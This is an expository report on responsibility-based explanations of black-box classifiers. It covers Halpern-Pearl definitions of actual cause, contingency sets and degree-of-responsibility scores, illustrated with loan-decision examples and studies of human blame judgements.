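# Responsibility-based explanations of black-box classifiers

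## Classifiers, single decisions and hypothetical changes

A responsibility-based explanation of a classifier's decision gives each part of the input a score for how strongly it caused that decision. To calculate the scores, an analyst makes hypothetical changes to the input, runs the classifier again and checks whether the decision stays the same. A part scores high if changing it, alone or with a few other parts, reverses the decision, and low if many other parts must change too. Researchers have applied the idea mainly to tables of personal data, such as credit applications, and to photographs.

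A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of answers. The description consists of features, such as age or debt, and each feature takes one of several possible values. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls a case, given as its list of feature values, an entity, and calls the classifier's answer its label. L(x₁, …, xₙ) is the label of the entity with values x₁ to xₙ. Label 1 stands for the bad outcome and label 0 for the good one, so a classifier that rejects a loan application returns 1.

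Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning*, describes a typical entity, John, an 18-year-old plumber who lives in Harlem and has an income of 70K, a debt of 10K and a basic education. The classifier refuses John a loan but would have granted it if he were 25 and otherwise the same. Responsibility scores are based on such comparisons between an entity and a version of it with one or more feature values changed.

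The analyst only has to run the classifier to make such a comparison. With black-box access, the analyst can submit inputs and see the resulting labels, but nothing else. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with white-box access, which lets the analyst inspect every layer of a neural network, and grey-box access, which adds some discretionary information such as the gradient (how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input). It also points out that the owner of a proprietary system need not reveal more than its top answer, and that such systems are common in healthcare. Black-box methods also work on different kinds of program, since a decision tree and a deep neural network both turn inputs into labels. However, two programs that agree on every input receive the same scores, however differently they compute, so an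 applicant can learn from the scores which entries mattered but not how the program calculated its answer. The search for informative changes may also take a great many runs.

Bertossi and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which a developer or an auditor needs to understand a bank's model as a whole, from local ones, which a customer needs to understand why the bank refused her. Responsibility scores are local because the analyst computes them for one entity at a time, and they may differ between two entities with the same label.

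Responsibility-based explanations also use attribution scores, each of which is a number for how much one feature value contributes to the label of one entity. Once the bank has scored every feature value, it can pick the highest score and tell the customer, in Bertossi and colleagues' example, that it denied her loan because of the number of inquiries into her credit history in the last seven days. (Banks often refuse applicants with many recent inquiries, to stop people from quickly opening accounts at several lenders.) In an image, the features are pixels, and the scores can be shown as colours over the picture to make a heat map. Researchers don't agree on what the number should measure. Chockler and colleagues complain that the best-known tools use different notions of explanation, so one tool's heat map is not directly comparable with another's output. Responsibility is one candidate,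 and its definition comes from the theory of causation.

### A loan decision with three features

Suppose a bank's classifier uses three yes-or-no features. Feature a is 1 if the applicant's debt is high, b is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and c is 1 if there have been many recent credit inquiries. The classifier refuses the loan if debt is high and at least one of the other two marks is present:

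L = a AND (b OR c)

The customer has all three marks, so her entity is (1, 1, 1), and the bank refuses her. Three features with two values each give eight possible entities. The last column compares each of them with hers.

| High debt (a) | Missed payment (b) | Many inquiries (c) | Label L | Changes from the customer's entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (denied) | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (granted) | debt |
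| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (denied) | payment |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (denied) | inquiries |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (granted) | debt, payment |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (granted) | debt, inquiries |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (granted) | payment, inquiries |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (granted) | all three |

Rows two to four show the single changes. Lowering the debt reverses the label. Removing only the missed payment or only the inquiries leaves the label unchanged, because the one that remains still satisfies the bracketed part of the formula.

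A test that changes one feature at a time would therefore identify debt as the only relevant mark. That is hard to accept, because the customer would have got her loan with high debt and neither of the other marks, as the seventh row shows. The missed payment and the inquiries each hide the other's effect, and a usable definition of cause must account for this.

Whether a single change reverses a decision depends on the customer. A second customer has high debt and a missed payment but few inquiries, so his entity is (1, 1, 0), and the bank refuses him too. Removing the missed payment changes his entity to (1, 0, 0), and he gets the loan. Under the same classifier, that change alone does not get the first customer her loan.

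Complete tables are practical only for classifiers with few features. Bertossi and colleagues ran their experiments on 10,459 credit records, each with 23 features, from a public challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Even if every feature had only two values, a complete table would need 8,388,608 rows.

### The classifier as a causal model

This report defines "cause" precisely, using causal models of the form in *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005). A causal model consists of variables and equations that set the values of some variables from the values of others. The paper's simplest example has variables for lightning, a lit match and a forest fire. The equation for the fire sets it to 1 if lightning or match is 1. The model takes conditions such as dry wood and enough oxygen as given.

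An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. Setting lightning to 0 reduces the fire's equation to "fire = match". Setting the fire to 0 leaves the lightning unchanged, because the equations work in one direction only, like assignments in a computer program.

A classifier fits this scheme with very little machinery. The loan model has four variables, a, b, c and L, and the only equation among them is the one for L. Background factors outside the model have set all three features to 1. The three single interventions then give:

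- debt set to 0: L = 0 AND (b OR c), which is 0 whatever b and c are;
- missed payment set to 0: L = a AND c, which is 1 for this customer;
- inquiries set to 0: L = a AND b, which is again 1.

In each case the other two features keep their values. This assumes that the inputs are causally independent. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) calls a set of variables causally independent if setting some of them never alters the rest. The account it analyses also assumes that every combination of input values occurs under some state of the background, so all eight rows in the loan example count as possible customers.

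Halpern and Pearl stress that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and that two closely related models of the same events can give different answers about what caused what. They accept this because the debate can then focus on which model represents the world better. A classifier leaves much less to debate, because the input format supplies the variables and the program supplies the equation. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) therefore treats the trained classifier itself as the causal model. The analyst still has some choice, since Bertossi (2026) notes in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* that an analyst may know that a certain feature must keep its value, and may then exclude it from all interventions. That feature can then no longer count as a cause, and the scores of the others may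 change as a result.

The model identifies causes of the classifier's output, and these causes carry no information about causes in the customer's life. If she had made the missed payment, she might have had to borrow the money, and her debt might have been even higher, but in the model, setting b to 0 leaves a unchanged. An entry also doesn't have to be true to be a cause. If the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, the mistaken entry can still be a cause because it is what the classifier received. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the difference between a model's causal structure and that of the phenomenon it represents crucial and easily overlooked. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) adopts the independence assumption for black-box models such as a loan classifier and accepts that any correlation between two features must then come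 from unknown background factors, never from one feature acting on the other.

Independence is more of a simplification for some inputs than for others. Chockler and colleagues argue that it is accurate for images, because covering part of a photograph leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated because cameras record real objects, but none of them acts on another. As evidence, they show photographs with random colour patches laid over them, which are still valid images. They allow that the assumption may fail for models that claim to learn causes and not just correlations. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern are more cautious. They imagine two coupled pixels, where switching on the first turns the second off even though the second has power, and they expect that good explanations will have to take such links into account. The two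 positions are compatible if they answer different questions. The coupling is in the device that produces the image, while the classifier accepts any grid of pixels. An explanation of the classifier alone can therefore ignore the coupling, but working out what the output would have been if the first pixel had never had power requires taking it into account.

Some features in tabular data overlap by definition, so changing one alone can produce an impossible record. In the FICO data, one feature counts credit inquiries over the last six months, and another counts the same inquiries but excludes the last seven days, so the second number can never exceed the first. If an analyst sets the first to 0 and leaves the second at 3, the classifier will still return a label, and a score may then depend on an applicant who could not exist. Domain knowledge could rule out such cases, but Bertossi found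 little research on building it into attribution scores in his 2023 survey.

### From actual causes to classifiers

The idea goes back to Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as something without which its effect would never have existed. Halpern and Pearl first published their definition of an "actual cause" (the cause of one particular event) in 2001 to handle cases where Hume's description fails. For example, if fire A burns down a house just before fire B arrives and would have burned it down anyway, fire A caused the loss even though the house would have been lost without it. Their definition therefore looks for dependence under altered circumstances, for instance with fire B absent. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, then made causation a matter of degree, so that each supporter of a candidate who wins 11–0 bears less responsibility for the victory than if the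 vote had been 6–5. They did not mean moral responsibility, and their definition deliberately ignores intentions and the alternatives open to an agent. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, applied causation and responsibility to databases, where the candidate causes are stored records and the hypothetical change is to delete or add one. In their example, a search for the genres of films by directors called Burton returns "Musical", and the records with the highest responsibility for that result include Tim Burton's *Sweeney Todd* and the entries for three different directors who share the surname. In 2020 Dan Suciu, a co-author of that paper, joined Bertossi and others to adapt the simplified database definitions to classifiers, with feature values in place of records. For images, Chockler, Kelly,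 Kroening and Sun developed ReX, a tool that approximates the responsibility of pixels, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their account of it in June 2026.

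## When a feature value is a cause: counterfactual causes and contingency sets

A feature value is a counterfactual cause of a label if changing that value alone reverses the label. Courts call this the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. In the loan example, where L = a AND (b OR c) and the customer's entity is (1, 1, 1), her high debt is a counterfactual cause, but her missed payment and her credit inquiries are not.

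With the but-for test alone, some decisions would have no cause. Suppose the bank refused everyone with a missed payment or many inquiries, whatever their debt, so that L = b OR c. This customer has both, so no single change would get her the loan, and the test would find no cause of the refusal in her file. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) describes the same problem with the forest fire. If lightning strikes and someone also drops a match, removing only one of them doesn't prevent the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore ask whether the fire depends on the match in a situation without lightning. It does, so the match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning.

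### Contingency sets

For a classifier, the altered situation is another version of the entity. Take an entity with label 1 and one of its features, F. A set Γ (gamma) of other features is a contingency set for F's value if it meets two conditions:

1. changing the features in Γ, and nothing else, leaves the label at 1;
2. changing the features in Γ and F as well turns the label to 0.

A feature value is an actual cause if it has a contingency set Γ. This set may be empty. Condition 1 then holds trivially and condition 2 is the but-for test, so every counterfactual cause is also an actual cause. Bertossi and colleagues write the two conditions as L(e\*) = L(e′) = 1 and L(e″) = 0, where e\* is the original entity, e′ is e\* after the changes to Γ, and e″ is e′ with F changed too.

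Condition 1 excludes irrelevant features. Suppose the bank also records the customer's postcode and the classifier ignores it. Changing her debt and her postcode together gets her the loan, so condition 2 alone would make the postcode a cause. But changing her debt alone reverses the label, which condition 1 forbids.

Each feature in the loan example has four candidate contingency sets. The table shows those for the debt and the missed payment. The results for the inquiries are the same as for the missed payment, with b and c swapped.

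| Feature value | Γ | Label after changing Γ | Label after changing the feature too | Contingency set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt (a = 1) | empty | 1 | 0 | yes |
| High debt | {b} | 1 | 0 | yes |
| High debt | {c} | 1 | 0 | yes |
| High debt | {b, c} | 0 | 0 | no |
| Missed payment (b = 1) | empty | 1 | 1 | no |
| Missed payment | {a} | 0 | 0 | no |
| Missed payment | {c} | 1 | 0 | yes |
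| Missed payment | {a, c} | 0 | 0 | no |

All three marks are therefore actual causes. The debt needs no other change, while the missed payment and the inquiries each need one. The degree of responsibility quantifies this difference. The table also shows that adding features to a contingency set can stop it from working, since {c} works for the missed payment but {a, c} does not.

Not every feature value is an actual cause under this definition. The second customer, with entity (1, 1, 0), has few inquiries, but that value is not an actual cause of his refusal. If Γ is empty, raising the number of inquiries leaves the label at 1. Every other choice of Γ includes his debt or his missed payment, and changing either of those gets him the loan without any change to the number of inquiries.

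If a feature has more than two values, the analyst must also specify which new values the features in Γ take. Bertossi and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is 30 and has been refused a loan. Setting her recent inquiries to zero wouldn't get her the loan at 30, but it would if she were 35. Her age, changed to 35, is therefore a contingency set for the inquiries. A contingency set is used to test whether the decision depends on a feature, so it can include changes that Alice couldn't make herself, such as being 35.

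### Three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl revised their 2001 definition of causality in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). All three versions require that the cause and the effect both happened, and that the cause contains nothing superfluous. Without the second requirement, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The versions differ in which contingencies they allow.

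Much of the definitions' complexity comes from variables that lie between cause and effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. Billy's throw makes a difference if Suzy doesn't throw, so a definition that tested only for this would count his throw as a cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions also require that the bottle still shatters without Suzy's throw when intermediate variables are reset to their actual values. One of these variables records whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. It didn't, and with that value restored and Suzy not throwing, the bottle doesn't shatter, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

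A black-box classifier has no intermediate variables that the analyst can see. Chockler and colleagues model an image classifier as a layer of inputs and a single node for the output, and they point out that this simplifies all the relevant definitions. The inputs are causally independent, so an input that the analyst leaves alone keeps its actual value and there is nothing to restore. The three versions then reduce to the following:

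- **2001.** F's value is a cause if some set Γ of other features meets conditions 1 and 2 above.
- **2005.** F's value is a cause if some Γ meets both conditions and, in addition, changing only a part of Γ (to the same new values) also leaves the label at 1.
- **2015.** A set of feature values is a cause if changing all of them reverses the label, with every other feature at its actual value, and no smaller part of the set could do the same.

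The simple definition in Bertossi and colleagues' paper is therefore the 2001 version applied to a classifier. In his 2026 paper on fault diagnosis, Bertossi presents the same two conditions as following the 2005 article. This is harmless there because the 2001 and 2005 versions agree for the faults he considers, but they can differ for classifiers.

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition, every cause in this setting is a single feature value. Causes under the 2001 version are single in every causal model. Under the 2005 version, a cause can involve more than one variable in some models, contrary to what Halpern and Pearl had claimed. Halpern found a counterexample in 2008, in which one voter can tamper with the two scanners that record another's vote. He also proved that causes are still single when no other variable influences them, which is true of a classifier's inputs.

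### Causes as minimal change sets

A change set is a set of features whose values can be changed together to reverse the label. It is minimal if none of its proper subsets is a change set. The causes under the 2015 version are exactly the minimal change sets. In a general causal model, that version lets the analyst hold some variables at their actual values while changing the supposed cause. In a classifier, holding the other inputs fixed has no effect because they don't change anyway, and holding the label fixed would make a reversal impossible. A cause therefore only has to be a change set with no superfluous features, which is a minimal change set.

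The customer with entity (1, 1, 1) has five change sets: {a}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Only {a} and {b, c} are minimal. Under the 2015 version, her debt is one cause of the refusal, and her missed payment and inquiries together are another. The missed payment alone is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He observes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts, and proves that every part of a 2015 cause is a cause under both earlier versions. To compare the versions fairly, one should therefore ask which feature values belong to some minimal change set.

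Bertossi (2020) uses this criterion for his x-Resp score in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*. A feature value counts towards the explanation if it belongs to a minimal change set, and the rest of that set is its contingency set. So two closely related papers on classifiers that Bertossi wrote or co-wrote use different definitions of a cause. The loan example doesn't show this difference because the missed payment and the inquiries are causes under both definitions.

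### A guarantor and a loaded gun

A different bank refuses applicants who have high debt, and also applicants who have a short credit history and no guarantor. Let a now stand for high debt, b for having a guarantor and c for a short history. Then

L = a OR (c AND NOT b)

The applicant has high debt, a guarantor and a short history, so her entity is (1, 1, 1) and the bank refuses her. Her label switches back and forth as the changes accumulate:

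| Changes | Entity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 1 (denied) |
| debt | (0, 1, 1) | 0 (granted) |
| debt, guarantor | (0, 0, 1) | 1 (denied) |
| debt, guarantor, history | (0, 0, 0) | 0 (granted) |

Under the simple definition, her short history is a cause of the refusal, with contingency set {a, b}. Changing the debt and the guarantor leaves the label at 1, as condition 1 requires, and changing the history as well turns it to 0, as condition 2 requires. Yet the bank's rule about short histories didn't apply to her, because she had a guarantor. The bank refused her for her debt and would have lent her the money despite her short history if the debt had been low.

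The two stricter versions give the expected answer. The 2005 version rules out {a, b} because changing only part of it, the debt, already reverses the label. No other set works, since {a} fails condition 1, while {b} and the empty set fail condition 2. Under the 2015 version, the debt is the only cause because {a} is the only minimal change set. The change set {a, b, c} contains {a}, so it is not minimal.

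The guarantor example has the same form as one that Hopkins and Pearl published in 2003 and Halpern retells, which led Halpern and Pearl to revise their definition. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. The first man loads the gun, the second doesn't fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. The third man's shot corresponds to the high debt, the loaded gun to the short history, and the second man's failure to fire to the guarantor. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun is a cause of death, with the contingency that the second man fires and the third does not. The 2005 revision rules this out because changing only the third man's action, which is part of the contingency, is enough to keep the prisoner alive.

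### When the definitions agree

The guarantor example depends on the fact that lowering the debt gets the applicant her loan, but removing the guarantor as well loses it again. If further changes never undo a reversed decision, so that every superset of a change set is also a change set, all three definitions pick out the same feature values. The proof for yes-or-no features has three steps.

Any cause under the 2015 version is also a cause under the simple definition. Suppose F belongs to a minimal change set M, and let Γ be the rest of M. Because M is minimal, changing Γ alone leaves the label at 1. Changing F as well reverses the label, so Γ meets both conditions.

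If Γ is a contingency set for F under the simple definition, it also meets the extra requirement of the 2005 version, that no part of Γ reverses the label. By condition 1, Γ is not a change set. Every superset of a change set is a change set, so no part of Γ is a change set either.

*From the 2005 version to the 2015 version.* Suppose Γ meets the 2005 requirements for F. Let Γ′ be a smallest subset of Γ that reverses the label when changed together with F. Any proper subset of Γ′ ∪ {F} that leaves out F is a subset of Γ, so changing it doesn't reverse the label. Any proper subset that includes F contains fewer features of Γ than Γ′ does, so changing it doesn't reverse the label either. Γ′ ∪ {F} is therefore a minimal change set that contains F.

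Only the middle step uses the assumption about supersets. So with yes-or-no features, the 2005 and 2015 versions select the same feature values for every classifier. The simple definition selects all of these and sometimes others.

With three or more values per feature, the last step can fail, because the 2005 version tests particular new values and the 2015 version considers all of them. Halpern takes an example from Weslake in which a lamp is on if at least two of three switches are in the same position, which can be −1, 0 or 1. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. The first switch seems irrelevant, yet its position is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions. If the second switch moves to 1, the lamp stays on because the first two switches now match. If the first switch then moves to 0, all three differ and the lamp goes off. However, the first switch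 belongs to no minimal change set, because moving either of the other two to 0 is enough to turn the lamp off.

Database queries often satisfy the assumption about supersets. One of Bertossi's examples amounts to a list of links between items, a list of marked items, and a query that checks whether any link joins two marked items. The links are 3–2, 1–4, 2–1 and 5–6, and items 1 to 4 are marked, so three links qualify. Deleting the mark on item 2 disables two of them and leaves 1–4. Deleting the link 1–4 as well changes the answer to "no", and no further deletion can change it back to "yes". The same holds for any query that only checks whether certain records exist together. Adding records can't make such a query false, so explaining a "yes" requires considering only deletions. A query that also requires some record to be absent can behave like the guarantor example.

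A classifier's input usually contains some values that help the applicant and some that harm her, and an analyst may change both kinds. The assumption can therefore fail even under the first bank's rule, L = a AND (b OR c). The customer with entity (1, 1, 0) would get the loan if his missed payment were removed, but not if he also acquired many inquiries, because having few inquiries was in his favour. The woman with all three marks has nothing in her favour, so each change can only help her, and her change sets satisfy the assumption.

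The assumption guarantees that the definitions agree, but they can also agree without it. They agree about the man with few inquiries, for whom the causes are his debt and his missed payment under every definition. They also agree on a three-feature classifier that Bertossi uses as an example. Changing the second feature reverses the label, and so does changing it along with either one of the others, but changing all three restores the original label. The second feature's value is still the only cause under every definition.

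### The case for each definition

Checking the simple definition for a proposed contingency set takes two runs of the classifier, one on e′ and one on e″. For a contingency set of ten features, a direct check of the 2005 requirements takes 1,024 runs, one for each non-empty subset and one for the whole set together with F. Confirming that the ten features and F form a minimal change set takes up to 2,047 runs. The simple definition saves fewer runs if the analyst is searching for causes and tries small sets before large ones, since the classifier has then already labelled most of the subsets.

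The extra causes are also arguably informative. If the applicant paid off her debt and lost her guarantor, her short history would count against her, and she may want to know that. Halpern discusses a similar question in law. One company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only the larger polluter is a cause, because the fish would have died whatever the smaller one did. But Halpern says the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause. The earlier versions also count it as a cause if the larger company could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if its only options were 0 and 100. Halpern doesn't think the right answer is clear.

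But the applicant asked why the bank refused her, and her short credit history played no part in the refusal. If the bank gives it as a reason, she may spend a year building up a credit history when she needed to reduce her debt. The warning about losing her guarantor is useful, but it concerns a different application from the one she made. The stricter versions are better on this point for explaining a single decision.

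Banning far-fetched contingencies would not fix the simple definition. In 2008 Halpern proposed ranking situations by how normal they are and accepting a contingency only if the situation in which the effect disappears is at least as normal as the actual one. This works well for a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, because the antidote would save the drinker only if the coffee were poisoned, which is less normal than what happened. In the guarantor example, the effect disappears for an applicant with low debt, a long history and no guarantor. Banks see such applicants every day, so the contingency would be allowed.

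The 2001 and 2005 versions are also sensitive to options that nobody chose. In an example that Halpern attributes to Livengood, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, and the loser's two supporters are not causes of the victory. If a third candidate also runs but gets no votes, those two supporters become causes under the 2001 and 2005 versions, though not under the 2015 version. This is because, if eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of the loser's supporters could then have produced a tie by switching to the third candidate too. For a classifier, adding an unused value to a feature's range can therefore turn other values in the entity into causes under the two earlier versions, even though the entity and its label remain the same.

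None of the three versions can make up for not seeing inside a black box. Suppose the first bank's program checks for missed payments before it looks at inquiries, and stops as soon as it finds one. It never reads this customer's inquiries, just as Billy's rock never hits the bottle. Halpern uses the forest fire example to show how one extra variable can capture such an order. Here the variable would record whether the program refused her because of inquiries after finding no missed payment. With that variable in the model, all three versions make the missed payment a cause on its own, and the inquiries are not part of any cause. An analyst who sees only inputs and labels does not have this variable, so must treat the missed payment and the inquiries alike.

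## The degree of responsibility

The definitions of an actual cause only answer yes or no, so they treat the customer's debt and her missed payment alike. The degree of responsibility also takes account of how many other changes each one needs. For a feature value that has a contingency set, it is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the number of features in the smallest contingency set. A feature value with no contingency set has degree 0. A counterfactual cause needs no other changes, so its degree is 1. Other causes have degrees of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and nothing can score between 1/2 and 1.

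Chockler and Halpern illustrate the formula with an election among eleven voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no voter could have changed the result alone. Five of the others would have to switch first, making the count 6–5, and then one more switch would elect the other candidate. So k is 5 and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5 to begin with, each of the six majority voters has degree 1, and the five who voted for the loser have degree 0. In a 1001–0 victory, each voter's degree is 1/501.

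The degree of responsibility depends on which variables the model contains. If a model of Suzy and Billy's rocks records only who threw, Suzy's throw has degree 1/2, because Billy's throw must be removed before hers matters. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, her throw has degree 1, because Billy's rock did not hit and the analyst can hold that fact fixed without changing anything. Chockler and Halpern add that some people may reject this test because it involves an accurate thrower missing an intact bottle, and that ruling out this scenario brings the degree back to 1/2. Likewise, if the bank's program stops reading the file once it finds a missed payment, the missed payment has degree 1 in a model that includes the order of the checks and 1/2 in one that does not.

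### Responsibility and blame

Calculating responsibility requires knowing the facts and how the model works. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as an expected degree of responsibility. They take the situations that an agent considered possible before acting, calculate the agent's responsibility in each, and average the results, weighting each by the probability the agent gave to that situation.

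In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has degree of blame 1/10. In court, the relevant beliefs may be those the agent should have held. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's fatal side effect is not to blame given what he actually believed, but a lawyer can argue that he should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

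Explaining a classifier's decision requires only responsibility. The analyst has the entity and can run the classifier, and so has no uncertainty about either to average over.

### x-Resp and the distance to reversal

Bertossi adapted the degree of responsibility to classifiers as the x-Resp score. The x-Resp of a feature value is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal change set that contains it, or 0 if none does.

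The customer with entity (1, 1, 1) has the minimal change sets {a} and {b, c}, so the debt has a score of 1, and the missed payment and the inquiries each have a score of 1/2. The table also covers the man with few inquiries and the bank that ignores debt.

| Rule | Entity | Distance to reversal | Debt (a) | Missed payment (b) | Inquiries (c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND (b OR c) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
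| a AND (b OR c) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b OR c | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The distance to reversal, d, is the smallest number of feature changes that reverses the label. For any classifier and any entity that has a change set, the highest x-Resp is 1/d, and the features that reach it are exactly those that belong to a change set of size d.

*No feature scores more than 1/d, and any feature that scores 1/d is in a change set of size d.* Suppose the smallest contingency set for a feature F has k features. Changing them together with F reverses the label, so these k + 1 features form a change set. No change set has fewer than d features, so k + 1 is at least d and the score 1/(k + 1) is at most 1/d. If the score equals 1/d, then k + 1 = d, so this change set has exactly d features.

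*Every feature in a change set of size d scores 1/d.* Let F be a feature in such a set. Changing the other d − 1 features doesn't reverse the label, because no change to fewer than d features can. Changing F as well does reverse it. The other d − 1 features are therefore a contingency set for F, so F scores at least 1/d. By the first part, it can't score more.

In Bertossi's formulation, a value has maximum responsibility exactly when it is changed in some "best" counterfactual entity, meaning one that reverses the label with the fewest changes. If the top score for a rejected loan application is 1/4, therefore, no combination of three or fewer changes would have got the applicant the loan.

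The proof also works for the simple definition of a contingency set and for the 2005 version, since no proper subset of M can reverse the label. The choice of definition therefore affects only the lower scores. For example, the debt of the woman with the guarantor scores 1 under every definition, but her short credit history scores 0 under x-Resp and 1/3 under the simple definition, where her debt and guarantor form the contingency set.

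Changing two features that share the top score may not change the classifier's decision. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who have at least one of marks p and q and at least one of marks r and s. An applicant with all four marks has two smallest change sets, {p, q} and {r, s}, so each mark scores 1/2. Removing p and r leaves her with q and s, and the bank still refuses her. She needs the change sets as well as the scores to know which marks to remove.

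### What the number does not mean

Responsibility scores, unlike Shapley values, have no fixed total, so a score of 1/2 for the missed payment does not mean that it accounts for half of the refusal. As the last column of the table shows, the voters' scores in the elections add up to 6 after a 6–5 vote and to 11/6 after an 11–0 vote. A bank also cannot find the responsibility of a group of features by adding their scores. For the man with few inquiries, the scores for debt and the missed payment add up to 2, but the maximum score for any cause is 1.

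Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, defend this feature of the formula. They cite the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who argues that several people can each be fully responsible for what they did together, and they point out that courts do not reduce a murder sentence merely because there were several murderers. A similar argument applies to classifiers. The man with few inquiries can get his loan by removing either of two marks, while the customer of the bank that ignores debt must remove both of hers. If the scores were shares of a fixed total, each mark would get 1/2 in both cases, and we could not see this difference from the scores.

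A feature's score also does not depend on how many contingency sets it has. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, describe a salsa team that can compete only if Alice and at least one of her three partners turn up. If nobody turns up, Alice's absence would have been decisive had any one of the partners come, while each partner's absence would have been decisive only if Alice had come. All four score 1/2, yet most people would probably blame Alice more. Similarly, if a bank requires proof of income and at least one of three references, and an applicant supplies none of them, each of the four missing documents scores 1/2.

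But that applicant needs only one way to get the loan, and it takes two documents however many alternatives there are. If the bank accepted a fourth kind of reference, a score based on counting would rise for the proof of income, although she would still need to supply that proof and one reference. A score based on the smallest contingency set is also easier to support with evidence, because finding one set of size k shows that the score is at least 1/(1 + k).

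Redundant features are a more serious problem. Suppose the first bank stores the high-debt mark in two fields, a₁ and a₂, and its classifier treats debt as high if either field is 1:

L = (a₁ OR a₂) AND (b OR c)

An analyst who changes a₁ alone finds no effect, because a₂ is still 1. Each debt field has the other as its contingency set, so the score for debt falls from 1 to 1/2, the same as the scores for the missed payment and the inquiries. With a third copy, it falls to 1/3, and the missed payment ranks above the debt. Neither the bank's lending policy nor the customer has changed. The effect depends on how the classifier uses the copies. If it required every copy to be 1 before it treated debt as high, each copy would still score 1.

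The degree of responsibility drops when components are redundant, which is useful in engineering. Chockler and Halpern propose it as a measure of fault tolerance, because a component has degree 1 if its failure alone would change the outcome. If a system must reach some condition at least once and reaches it in three states, each state has degree 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two. Similarly, when a bank customer's debt is recorded in two fields, a score of 1/2 correctly indicates that correcting one field will not get her the loan. The score is misleading if she wants to know whether her debt matters, since she has only one debt. An analyst who knows that the fields are copies can treat them as a single feature and change them together.

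The degree of responsibility also depends on what counts as one change. Lagnado and colleagues give the example of a game that a team loses if any player's answer is wrong by more than 2. Player A is out by 3 and player B by 5. If one change corrects a player's whole answer, B needs one change before A becomes decisive, so A's responsibility is 1/2. If one change corrects an answer by only one point, B needs three changes, so A's responsibility is 1/4. A bank makes the same choice when it decides whether to record inquiries as one number or as several yes-or-no columns, such as "more than two" and "more than four".

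The degree of responsibility counts any new value for a feature as a single change, however large. In *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, Bertossi (2023) gives the example of John, a loan applicant. His age scores 1 because he would get the loan if he were 25, and his income scores 1/2 because a higher income would help only if he also lived in Brooklyn. His age would score 1 even if 25 were the only age at which the bank accepted him. Bertossi therefore recommends the plain formula for features with two values and a generalised score, RESP, for features with more.

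### Does the formula match human judgement?

Between 2010 and 2013, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan tested whether people assign responsibility in line with the formula. Participants judged team members, some of whom had succeeded at their own task and others had failed. The experimenters used "blame" in its everyday sense and left out differences in what the team members knew or intended.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, had 69 participants each play ten rounds of a game with three computer players. Everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. Each participant then rated all four players' responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. Each participant played under one of three rules for winning: the players' errors had to add up to no more than 6, every player had to be within 2 of the correct answer, or at least one player had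 to be exactly correct.

They compared the formula with a but-for test, which gives full responsibility to decisive players and none to others, and with a model that matches responsibility to the size of a player's error. Suppose no player's error may exceed 2, and the errors are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The formula gives the first two players 5 out of 10 each and the others nothing. The but-for test gives nobody any responsibility, because correcting one player would not have saved the team. The matching model gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. Across participants, the median correlation with the ratings was 0.61 for the formula, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the matching model. The formula fit best for 52 participants and the matching model for the other 17. But ratings also rose with the size of the error where the formula predicts no difference, for example between two players who had both exceeded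 the limit.

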